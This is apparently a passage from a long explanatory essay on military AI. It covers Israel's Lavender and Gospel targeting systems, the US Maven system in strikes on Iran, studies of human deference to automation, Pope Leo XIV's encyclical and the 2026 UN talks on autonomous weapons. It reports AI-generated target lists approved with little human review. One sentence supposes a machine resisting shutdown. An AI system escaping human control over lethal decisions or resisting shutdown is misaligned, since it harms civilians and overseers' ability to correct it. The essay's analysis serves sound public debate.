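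The IDF, Israel's military, disputes most of this. It told The Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

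The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with the presentation that Human Rights Watch found, in which the head of AI at an Israeli intelligence unit described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch could not be certain that this tool was Lavender, but thought it was either Lavender or a closely related tool. In the dispute about reviews, both accounts could be accurate, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems.

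A related system, the Gospel, proposes buildings as targets. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, many of them selected with AI, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Sylvia (2025) concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it.

### Do people defer to the machine?

Experiments suggest people often defer to a computer, even when they have time to check it. In a 1999 study, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid was usually right, and the students knew the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something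 the instruments contradicted, about 65% of responses followed the bad advice.

Trained soldiers have made mistakes similar to those of the students in the simulator. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

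Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a larger test in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge deferred to it too readily, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. So deference isn't inevitable, and good training may reduce it. But a short course on a new targeting system could teach an officer just enough to trust it too much.

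### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The US military began Project Maven in 2017, the year of the founders' letter, to find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner until its employees objected. The project's successor, the Maven Smart System, combines video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the steps leading to a strike: software draws a yellow box around a possible target, a user selects it, the system uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, and the user orders the strike. Anthropic's Claude has supplied the system's language functions.

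According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That is about one every 86 seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. These averages do not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list in advance.

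In an army exercise, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so each person handled about a hundred times as much work. CSIS thinks that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. The founders had predicted war "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". People can still comprehend a campaign at this pace, though they may not be able to check it.

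On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. Both explanations could be true, because software that uses an old map repeats its errors, and a hurried reviewer may not check for a newer map.

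### Has automation spared civilians?

The Israeli military says that the Gospel has reduced civilian casualties. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Either could be right, but neither has published the comparison needed to show it, of civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without the software. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven, declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Even if the software makes each strike more accurate, an army that uses it to carry out ten times as many strikes may kill more civilians overall.

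Air defence provides the better case. Ukraine is buying 8,000 Octopus interceptors, which steer themselves in the final approach to the Shahed drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026). A Shahed destroyed in the air cannot hit an apartment block, though its debris can still kill.

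## On what grounds does the Catholic Church object?

The Catholic Church objects to autonomous weapons mainly because it believes that only a person, acting on conscience, may decide to kill. The Church's diplomats have said since 2014 that better technology would not meet this objection. On general AI, the Church differs from the scientists in worrying more that the owners of the machines will use them to dominate everybody else than that the machines will escape their owners' control. Pope Leo XIV brought both subjects together in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), the encyclical he published in May 2026.

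### Thirteen years of statements in Geneva

The Holy See raised autonomous weapons at the CCW in November 2013, the month states agreed to start discussing them. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (2013), Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, its representative in Geneva, dealt mostly with remotely piloted drones, which already had a person in charge. He argued that this person needs training, good information and "reasonable and sufficient time" to make an ethical decision, and that drone operators did not necessarily have them. About ten years later, an Israeli officer described spending twenty seconds on each name proposed by the AI system Lavender.

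Tomasi went further in May 2014, at the first CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. According to the text in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), he asked whether machines that complied with the law of war could truly replace people in decisions over life and death, and replied, "The answer is no." He said that an "ethical governor" like Ronald Arkin's would not be sufficient even if it worked. His objection differed from that of many critics at the time, who argued that machines could not obey the law.

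He also made the familiar contingent arguments about accountability, proliferation and war becoming easier. He thought small states and armed groups probably could not develop complex autonomous weapons themselves, which looks too optimistic now that anyone can buy the parts.

Tomasi also said that studies of soldiers show a natural aversion to killing, which can lead to moments of compassion in battle. In the best-known research of this kind, S. L. A. Marshall claimed that most American infantrymen in the Second World War did not fire at the enemy, but later historians doubted that he had ever collected the data. Arkin's survey figures from Iraq suggest that compassion is unreliable too. Tomasi conceded that people apply such qualities imperfectly in war, but he argued that no one can program them into a machine.

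The Holy See's demands have become more specific over time. In 2015 Tomasi said it would be wise to prohibit lethal robotic weapons that people cannot effectively control (Vatican Radio, 2015). Abi Ghanem and Saldi (2021), of the Holy See's mission in Geneva, complained in their introduction to a collection of its statements that fascination with technology has often outpaced thought about responsibility. Calls for a moratorium followed, including one in 2024 (Catholic News Agency, 2024). In May 2025 the Holy See (2025) told the UN in New York that it strongly supported a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons by 2026.

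In its latest paper, submitted to the CCW conference of November 2026, the Holy See asks for an immediate moratorium during negotiations, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). It then wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. News reports and Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, described the proposal more simply as a request for a ban. The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an international organisation to oversee AI.

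The prohibition would cover weapons that target human beings and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Read literally, this is stricter than the proportionality rule in the law of war. Yet it may permit a drone that hunts tanks in an empty valley, because the drone targets a vehicle and the deaths of the crew inside are not accidental.

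### From the Rome Call to *Antiqua et nova*

The Vatican has also tried to influence companies directly. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge to develop AI that is transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. Microsoft and IBM signed at the start, and Cisco and Salesforce joined later. The pledge has no means of enforcement and no rule on weapons, so companies that sign it can still supply armies.

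Pope Francis discussed autonomous weapons in his message for the World Day of Peace on January 1, 2024. He wrote that they can never be morally responsible, and that the human capacity for moral judgment is more than a collection of algorithms. Tomasi had used a similar phrase in his speech ten years earlier. Francis also asked for a binding treaty on AI in general. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who now represents the Holy See in Geneva, recalled the message at the arms talks there that March.

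In June Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit, where he told leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he said, a line that CBCEW's *Holy See* (2024) and many others have since repeated. He also distinguished between choosing and deciding. A machine can choose by using a rule or a statistical estimate to pick an option, but only people can decide, which for Francis involves the heart as well as the intellect. On this view the campaigners and the Red Cross lawyers are both partly right, since the weapon chooses who dies but cannot decide it. Francis feared an attack in which a weapon chose whom to kill without any person deciding.

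Two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, in January 2025. It argues that AI is a product of human intelligence and should not be mistaken for an artificial form of it. It says that a language model completes tasks, whereas a person's intelligence belongs to a body, grows through relationships and seeks the truth for its own sake. The note also calls autonomous weapons a grave ethical concern and says they make war easier to wage, which conflicts with the principle that war must be a last resort.

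### The reasoning without the theology

In Catholic teaching, dignity is the worth every human being has because God made each person in his image. People don't earn this worth and can't lose it, even by committing a crime or joining an enemy army. Software that gives a man a score and marks him for attack above some threshold treats him as a set of measurements. USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the American bishops, quotes Leo calling this "reducing victims to data".

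One objection to the secular version of the dignity argument is that killing someone with an artillery shell doesn't respect their dignity either. The Church can agree, because Leo doesn't claim that being killed by a gunner is dignified. He writes that AI "does not remove the intrinsic inhumanity of conflict". But he still has to explain why being killed by a machine is worse, and he relies on conscience to do so.

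Conscience is a person's own judgment that a particular act is right or wrong, and the person has to answer for it. Suppose an officer correctly calculates that an air strike would destroy a radar and kill four civilians. He still has to decide whether to order it. He may refuse, or he may give the order and regret it for the rest of his life or stand trial for it. A program with the same figures just produces a result. This is roughly what Leo means by "Moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation". Nass (2026) similarly argues in *Machines must never decide over life and death* that something without a conscience or any understanding of dignity should never hold the power to kill.

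Someone who thinks human judgment is computation in the brain won't accept this, and the encyclical can't prove them wrong. But the Church's objection may not depend on settling that question. Even if a machine reasoned about ethics as well as a person, it could not be punished or make amends, so nobody would be accountable for a death it caused. This part of the Church's case is close to Robert Sparrow's argument about responsibility and has the same weakness, since the commander who sent the machine may be able to answer for the death.

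Leo also holds that technology is never neutral, whereas many engineers say that a tool is good or bad only according to how someone uses it. He says technology "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it" (quoted in Cusimano Love 2026, *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*). In targeting software, for example, somebody has to set the score at which a person becomes a target, so a choice made before any user opens the program affects who dies. Responsibility therefore starts with the designers. Balthasar (2026), in *Why 'human control' over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, concludes that human control has to cover a weapon's whole life, not only the moment of attack.

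### What the encyclical asks of armies

Leo XIV, the first American pope, has a degree in mathematics. Soon after his election in 2025, he said he had taken his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) dealt with the factory workers of the industrial revolution. He signed his own encyclical on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He published it ten days later. Catholics owe an encyclical serious assent, but they may disagree about how it applies to a particular weapon.

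Leo judges military AI by three criteria: personal responsibility, time for moral judgment, and the protection of civilians. He says responsibility must be "clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design a system to those who rely on it. The second criterion may be the hardest for armies to accept, because they buy targeting software such as Maven largely for its speed. A commander who gives every officer enough time to make a conscientious decision will lose much of that advantage.

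Paragraph 200 turns these concerns into three requirements:

- People must be able to trace a decision back to whoever made it, so that nobody can blame "the machine".
- Lethal force must remain under human control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible".
- Countries must develop a shared framework to restrain the arms race in AI and protect civilians and infrastructure.

"Self-aware" is an unusual word in this debate. Leo presumably means that the person in control must know what he is doing and that he is the one doing it. A tired officer who approves his hundredth target of the night has a veto and leaves a record, which might satisfy the first requirement but probably not the second. The American government's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", doesn't specify what state the person judging must be in.

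### Does it rule out every autonomous weapon?

Leo writes that nobody may hand over a decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). This is wider than a ban on autonomous weapons in one respect and possibly narrower in another.

The word "opaque" makes Leo's sentence wider than the treaty that Stop Killer Robots proposes. The treaty would not cover Lavender, because the software is not a weapon and an officer approved each of its targets. Leo's sentence arguably does cover it. If the officer could not see why the software had marked a man and had no time to find out, he had in effect delegated the decision to an opaque process.

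Leo's objection may be narrower because the word "decision" is open to interpretation. For example, a drone might hunt one type of tank in one valley for an hour. In the Red Cross's view, the commander decides to use force when launching the drone. If so, the drone only carries out the decision, and Leo has no objection as long as the commander was well informed. But if the decision is the choice to attack a particular tank at a particular moment, the drone makes it, and Leo forbids the weapon.

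Paragraph 198 supports the stricter reading, since it rules out entrusting any "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The American bishops apply that sentence to weapons that kill people or destroy infrastructure without human intervention in the operation. But destroying an incoming missile is also irreversible, and Leo is unlikely to want a ship's crew to approve each shot. The encyclical most clearly excludes machines that select people to kill. It seems to allow missile defences, and Catholics can reasonably disagree about machines that hunt vehicles. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a group of Catholic theologians applied the Church's teaching in a court brief.

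The same paragraph endorses instilling values in AI. This is consistent with the claim that machines can't make moral judgments, because a system can behave better or worse without being fit to decide whether someone dies. Training a guard dog not to bite children, for example, doesn't make it fit to judge people. Tomasi had said much the same about the ethical governor. Leo adds that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality.

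### What Leo means by "disarm"

When Leo presented the encyclical, he said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and that he chose the strong word deliberately. He compared AI to nuclear energy, which he wants to serve everyone. In paragraph 110, disarming AI extends beyond weapons to freeing it from a mentality of "armed" competition that is also economic, the race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets. It also means rejecting the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern, and ending monopolies over the technology. He says regulation alone would not be enough.

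On this point Leo agrees with the scientists who fear a race, but for a different reason. Paul Christiano wants companies to slow down because they may lose control of their systems. Leo would object even if they kept control, because only a handful of companies would have it. His remedy is much less specific than his criticism. It calls for a change in mentality, which negotiators can't count as they count warheads, and he doesn't say which laws would break up a monopoly on AI or how much computing power one company may own.

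The anniversary he chose shows how important work is to him. *Antiqua et nova* had already warned that AI can deskill workers, put them under automated surveillance and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks, even though its makers promise to free them from drudgery. The encyclical also deals with families, education, the environment, democracy and human trafficking, and only a small part of it is about war.

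The Church says comparatively little about general AI. *Antiqua et nova* notes that some researchers hope for superintelligence while others fear it would eclipse the human person, but does not predict whether it will arrive. It uses the term "existential risk" for autonomous weapons that might threaten whole regions or humanity itself. By Cusimano Love's account, Leo's encyclical disputes the idea, once voiced by Elon Musk, that people are merely the bit of code that starts up a superior machine intelligence. This objection concerns what human beings are for, so it would still apply if superintelligence turned out to be safe.

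Leo came closer to the scientists' worry in a post on X on October 30, 2026. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he wrote that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences people can't adequately foresee or control. He added that people must "when necessary, reject its applications". He was stating a principle, not making a forecast, and he did not ask for a ban on superintelligence. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes another of his remarks, that "machines are tools, not persons". A researcher who worries about loss of control might reply that a machine doesn't need to be a person to resist being switched off.

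### Anthropic at the launch

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the presentation of the encyclical at the Vatican. According to Cusimano Love, Olah regularly consults Catholic thinkers on the ethics of Claude, the company's model. The pope believes that designers give a technology its character, so he has good reason to talk to them. Olah's presence also fitted the encyclical's approval of instilling values in AI.

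Anthropic's presence at the event is also easy to criticise. Leo was warning about power in the hands of a few technology companies, and Anthropic is one of them. It could expect to look more trustworthy for having taken part. Its model was also part of Maven, which American forces had used in Iran less than three months earlier. Cusimano Love argues that the Church can speak frankly because, unlike the companies, it isn't selling AI. That is a fair point about the Church's motives, but it would be stronger if no AI company had shared the platform. Still, Leo didn't soften the text for his guest, and it condemns the race Anthropic is in.

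Others in Silicon Valley told the pope to keep to his own subject. Whether a machine may decide to kill isn't a technical question, so the Church hardly needs technical expertise to address it, though it has some through more than 1,400 universities and a scientific academy whose members include many Nobel laureates. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, which builds Maven, has instead attacked on religious grounds. According to Cusimano Love, he claimed in lectures near the Vatican that people who propose to regulate AI are the Antichrist.

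### Is just war theory "outdated"?

The encyclical's most disputed passage among Catholics calls just war theory outdated. The theory goes back to St Augustine in the fifth century and Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth. It sets conditions for going to war, such as a just cause, a legitimate authority and the failure of all other means, and limits how a war may be fought. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of the faith, still lists strict conditions for military self-defence and connects them to this tradition.

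Leo's interpreters disagree about how much of just war theory he rejected. Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Bulgaria in November, said the pope considers the theory superseded, according to InfoVaticana. Cusimano Love, who advises the Holy See's mission to the UN, thinks reports that he overthrew it went too far. She notes that Leo mentions "just war" once and peace 67 times, that he keeps a narrow exception for self-defence, such as Ukraine's, and that he wants more protection for civilians, as the theory does. She thinks he objects mainly to governments that use the theory as an excuse, and gives the example of Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, invoking Augustine to justify the attacks on Iran. Leo is an Augustinian and led the order for twelve years.

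The strongest objection to Leo calling just war theory outdated is that he still needs it. The duties to spare civilians and to keep harm in proportion came into international law partly from just war thinking, and the Holy See's paper relies on both. Without criteria very like the old ones, a bishop will have trouble telling a Catholic officer that a strike was wrong, or that Russia's invasion was unjust and Ukraine's defence was not. If people forget those criteria because the theory has been called outdated, armies may end up with fewer moral limits.

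The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026) recalls that Aquinas insisted on making distinctions before he called anything permissible. Here it helps to distinguish two uses of just war theory. A government can use it to justify a war it has already decided to fight, or it can be used to limit war by setting conditions that most wars fail to meet. Leo can consistently reject the first use and keep the second. Francis had moved in this direction in 2020, when he wrote that it was very difficult to invoke the old criteria for a just war today. But "outdated" is a poor word for the theory if Leo means to keep its limits, and the disagreement between Czerny and Cusimano Love suggests that he should have explained himself better. The Holy See's November paper avoids this disagreement because it argues from the law of war and does not discuss whether armed defence is legitimate.

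### Would the other side disarm?

People who work in defence are more likely to say that Leo's demands are unrealistic. Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, describes a moral conflict between his faith and his profession. In practice, a country that waits for a person to decide may lose to one that doesn't, particularly where the enemy jams radio links.

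Leo's requirement of a shared international framework is a partial reply, since he wants rivals to accept the limits together, but he doesn't make the ban on delegating lethal decisions wait for an agreement. The ban would rule out fewer weapons than it first appears to. Ukraine's drones with last-mile software attack a target that a person has already picked, so they seem to meet his standard even if they lose radio contact. The Hornet might not, if its software chooses which truck to hit. For now, a Catholic officer could accept the encyclical and still use most of the drones at the front. That may change if jamming improves or operators become scarce.

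Leo also rejects political realism, the view that conflict between states is inevitable and that each must therefore arm itself. He denies that peace is utopian, citing Europe's recovery after the Second World War, the American civil rights movement and the end of apartheid. These are good evidence that people can settle bitter conflicts by means other than arms. The European case helps him less, because Western Europe rebuilt under the protection of American nuclear weapons, and he thinks it is a mistake to believe that security depends on nuclear deterrence. Historians disagree about how much deterrence contributed, so Europe's recovery does not clearly support either side.

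The Vatican connects the two technologies in practice. InfoVaticana's *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Vatican promoted a Rome declaration that would limit military AI and keep it from controlling nuclear weapons. This aim is more modest than disarmament, and realists can support it too, since no government gains from a nuclear launch it did not order.

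### How far other religions agree

Many religious bodies share the Church's conclusion about autonomous weapons. In 2023, Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined an interfaith statement that called for "urgent united action against killer robots". The World Council of Churches, to which many Protestant and most Orthodox churches belong, has supported a ban and published a campaign guide for congregations. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call in January 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. Signing commits them only to the Call's general principles.

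American evangelicals have been more willing to accept military AI. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles that many evangelical leaders signed. The signers say that AI may reduce loss of life in war and better protect non-combatants, and they judge its use by just war principles. Like Leo, they deny that anyone can delegate moral responsibility to a machine. But they require only "human oversight or review" of lethal action, which would allow the review to take place after someone has been killed.

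The Russian Orthodox Church is further from the Catholic position. Its priests bless nuclear weapons, which Pope Leo wants to abolish, and Patriarch Kirill has supported the invasion of Ukraine. Religious agreement is difficult to measure because most faiths have no equivalent of a pope. A Buddhist organisation or a council of imams that signs a statement speaks only for its own members, and believers elsewhere may never have heard of it.

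## What have campaigners achieved at the United Nations?

Campaigners got autonomous weapons onto the agenda of a UN arms treaty within a year, and diplomats now use much of the campaigners' vocabulary. Thirteen years later there is still no binding rule. In November 2026 most of the countries meeting in Geneva wanted to negotiate one, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

### How the subject reached Geneva

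Governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was less than seven months old. Christof Heyns had raised the issue at the Human Rights Council in May 2013, but several governments preferred to leave weapons to arms control diplomats. France, which chaired the CCW that year, proposed discussing them there. In November the member states agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on emerging technologies in this area, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists mostly of diplomats, and any member state can take part.

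The CCW is a short framework treaty from 1980 with separate protocols on particular weapons, and each country chooses which protocols to accept. States used it to ban blinding lasers in 1995, which gave campaigners some reason for optimism, but they have achieved little there since. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, notes that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. States did add a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing unexploded munitions and doesn't restrict any weapon.

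### How the consensus rule works

CCW members do not vote on proposals. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and a proposal passes if nobody does, so any one of the 128 members can block it. The rule also covers procedure, including the agenda and who may attend, so a determined objector can delay discussion of weapons for days.

Russia has repeatedly obstructed the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In March 2022, it held up an expert meeting for two days until the Brazilian chair made the meeting informal. This let members talk but ended the recording and live streaming, which Stop Killer Robots complained about. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other members restricted observers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer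 Robots Ban* reports that "a few other countries" helped Russia keep the talks at a low level in 2018. The review conference of December 2021 ended without a conclusive agreement.

There is a reasonable case for the consensus rule. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and India all belong to the CCW, partly because nobody can outvote them on their own weapons. Any protocol they agreed to would bind the armies that matter most. Campaigners accepted this trade-off in 2013, and many now regret it.

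### Principles, two tiers and a rolling text

In 2019 CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also agreed to check whether new weapons are legal and to consider the risk that terrorists might acquire them. Under another principle, policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human. None of the principles forbids anything that was legal before, and both the Pentagon and a supporter of a total ban could accept them all.

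By 2022 several European governments, including France and Germany, were promoting a two-part approach under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the rest. This resembles what the campaign and the Red Cross want, but it would prohibit much less. Using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal, so the prohibition would mostly clarify existing law. The campaign and the Red Cross would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which many governments think could sometimes be lawful.

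In 2023 the members told the expert group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in UNODA, 2025). The group was to do so "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. In a speech published in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch representative called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula". The mandate let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document, the "rolling text", which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

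The rolling text described an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon and the Red Cross do. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term, "judgement", with the one campaigners prefer, "control". Early in 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will, some participants complained that the text no longer included previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

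The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) said that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. This description has no legal force, and some countries attached conditions to it. Türkiye, for example, said it would join the consensus only on a "clear understanding" of what the set of elements meant, according to a UN transcript. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames Russia and the United States. Magnus Løvold's account of the talks is the most detailed available, but he works for Lex International, which campaigns for new law on these weapons.

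### Votes in New York

Campaigners and friendly governments, led by Austria, have also used the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority to pass. These are the votes in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The full Assembly later adopted each resolution.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What states asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 (Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia) | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
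| 2024 | 161 | 3 (Belarus, North Korea, Russia) | 13 | Two days of consultations in New York in May 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5, including Russia and the United States | 8 | Completion of the CCW text "with a view to future negotiation" |

The small decline in support means little, because the totals depend partly on which countries are present to vote. The American vote is more important, since the United States had supported the 2023 resolution. Voting for any of these resolutions also committed a government to little. Even in 2025, as Stop Killer Robots explains, governments were only urging the CCW to finish preparing for a possible negotiation. A no vote doesn't always show opposition to rules, since India voted against the first resolution partly because it considered the CCW the proper place for the subject.

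In October 2023 António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross, jointly asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. At the start of 2026, states were still arguing about whether to begin negotiations.

### Five days and a night in November 2026

Support for starting negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the following August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 CCW members. On October 22, a group of 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, asked the coming review conference for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the Irish-led timetable, under which experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and present a draft protocol that year.

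The conference opened on Monday, November 16. Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The exclusions caused trouble all week. On the last day, members of the delegation from Egypt, which has signed but never ratified the convention, shouted at the conference chair.

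Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports. That is about three-quarters of the CCW's members. The campaign also counts 130 supporters worldwide and only about a dozen opponents, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted negotiators to finish within a year. More states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and this proposal is the one that shrank. Løvold's account gives the successive versions:

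| When | What was on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
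| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well as to "negotiate", even though the convention's full title refers to prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain weapons.

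Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters about the agreement at about 4:30 a.m. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, after which states will decide whether it should be binding. Stanciuc, citing Politico, says the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Løvold writes that states could still adopt the result as a "binding protocol", but that Russia or the United States could veto this at a later meeting.

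The majority gave in because it feared leaving without a deal. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, saying on Friday that no deal "would be terrible for the world". Brazil was one of the seven countries that had asked for a treaty in a year. This fear gave a great advantage to the governments that could accept failure, and by Friday night everyone in the room knew which ones they were.

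### Is "elaborate" worse than "negotiate"?

Campaigners called the mandate watered down. The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, hailed a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half full or half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

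The new mandate is a small advance on the old one. The experts previously had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" and now have to produce the instrument. Thöni told AFP that the experts should work out which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)), so he at least thinks the two-part approach still applies.

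The verb may matter less than the night's argument about it suggests. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later states adopted a binding treaty. But those states had agreed from the start to write a convention, whereas an "instrument" can be a treaty, a declaration or a list of good practices. Losing "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" probably did more damage than losing "negotiate", because the experts could now fulfil their mandate with a document that prohibits nothing.

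### Who blocked the treaty?

Most accounts describe Russia as the main obstacle on procedure and in the final hours. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News says that advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia". Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians were filibustering in bad faith, while the Americans were looking for a consensus. Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. According to Løvold, other delegates suspected a "two-level game", in which a negotiator uses limits set at home as leverage abroad.

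Løvold's headline groups Russia and the United States together, and he describes both as chipping away at the text. His chronology supports the charge against Russia better, since Russia refused the last few words. Still, the American delegation had asked for five years of talks about optional guidelines, so it got most of what it wanted. A government that opposes a treaty has less need to be confrontational when another government is certain to veto it. It's impossible to know what the Americans would have done if Russia had given way at two in the morning.

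Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument", although both had called for a strict negotiating mandate a month earlier. The Guardian reported that Ukraine, China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or at least willingness to accept one. China may give up little by taking this position, because in a 2022 paper it defined "unacceptable" weapons so narrowly that hardly any army would want one. They had to be lethal, impossible to stop once started, and able to learn beyond human expectations.

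### The case against a treaty

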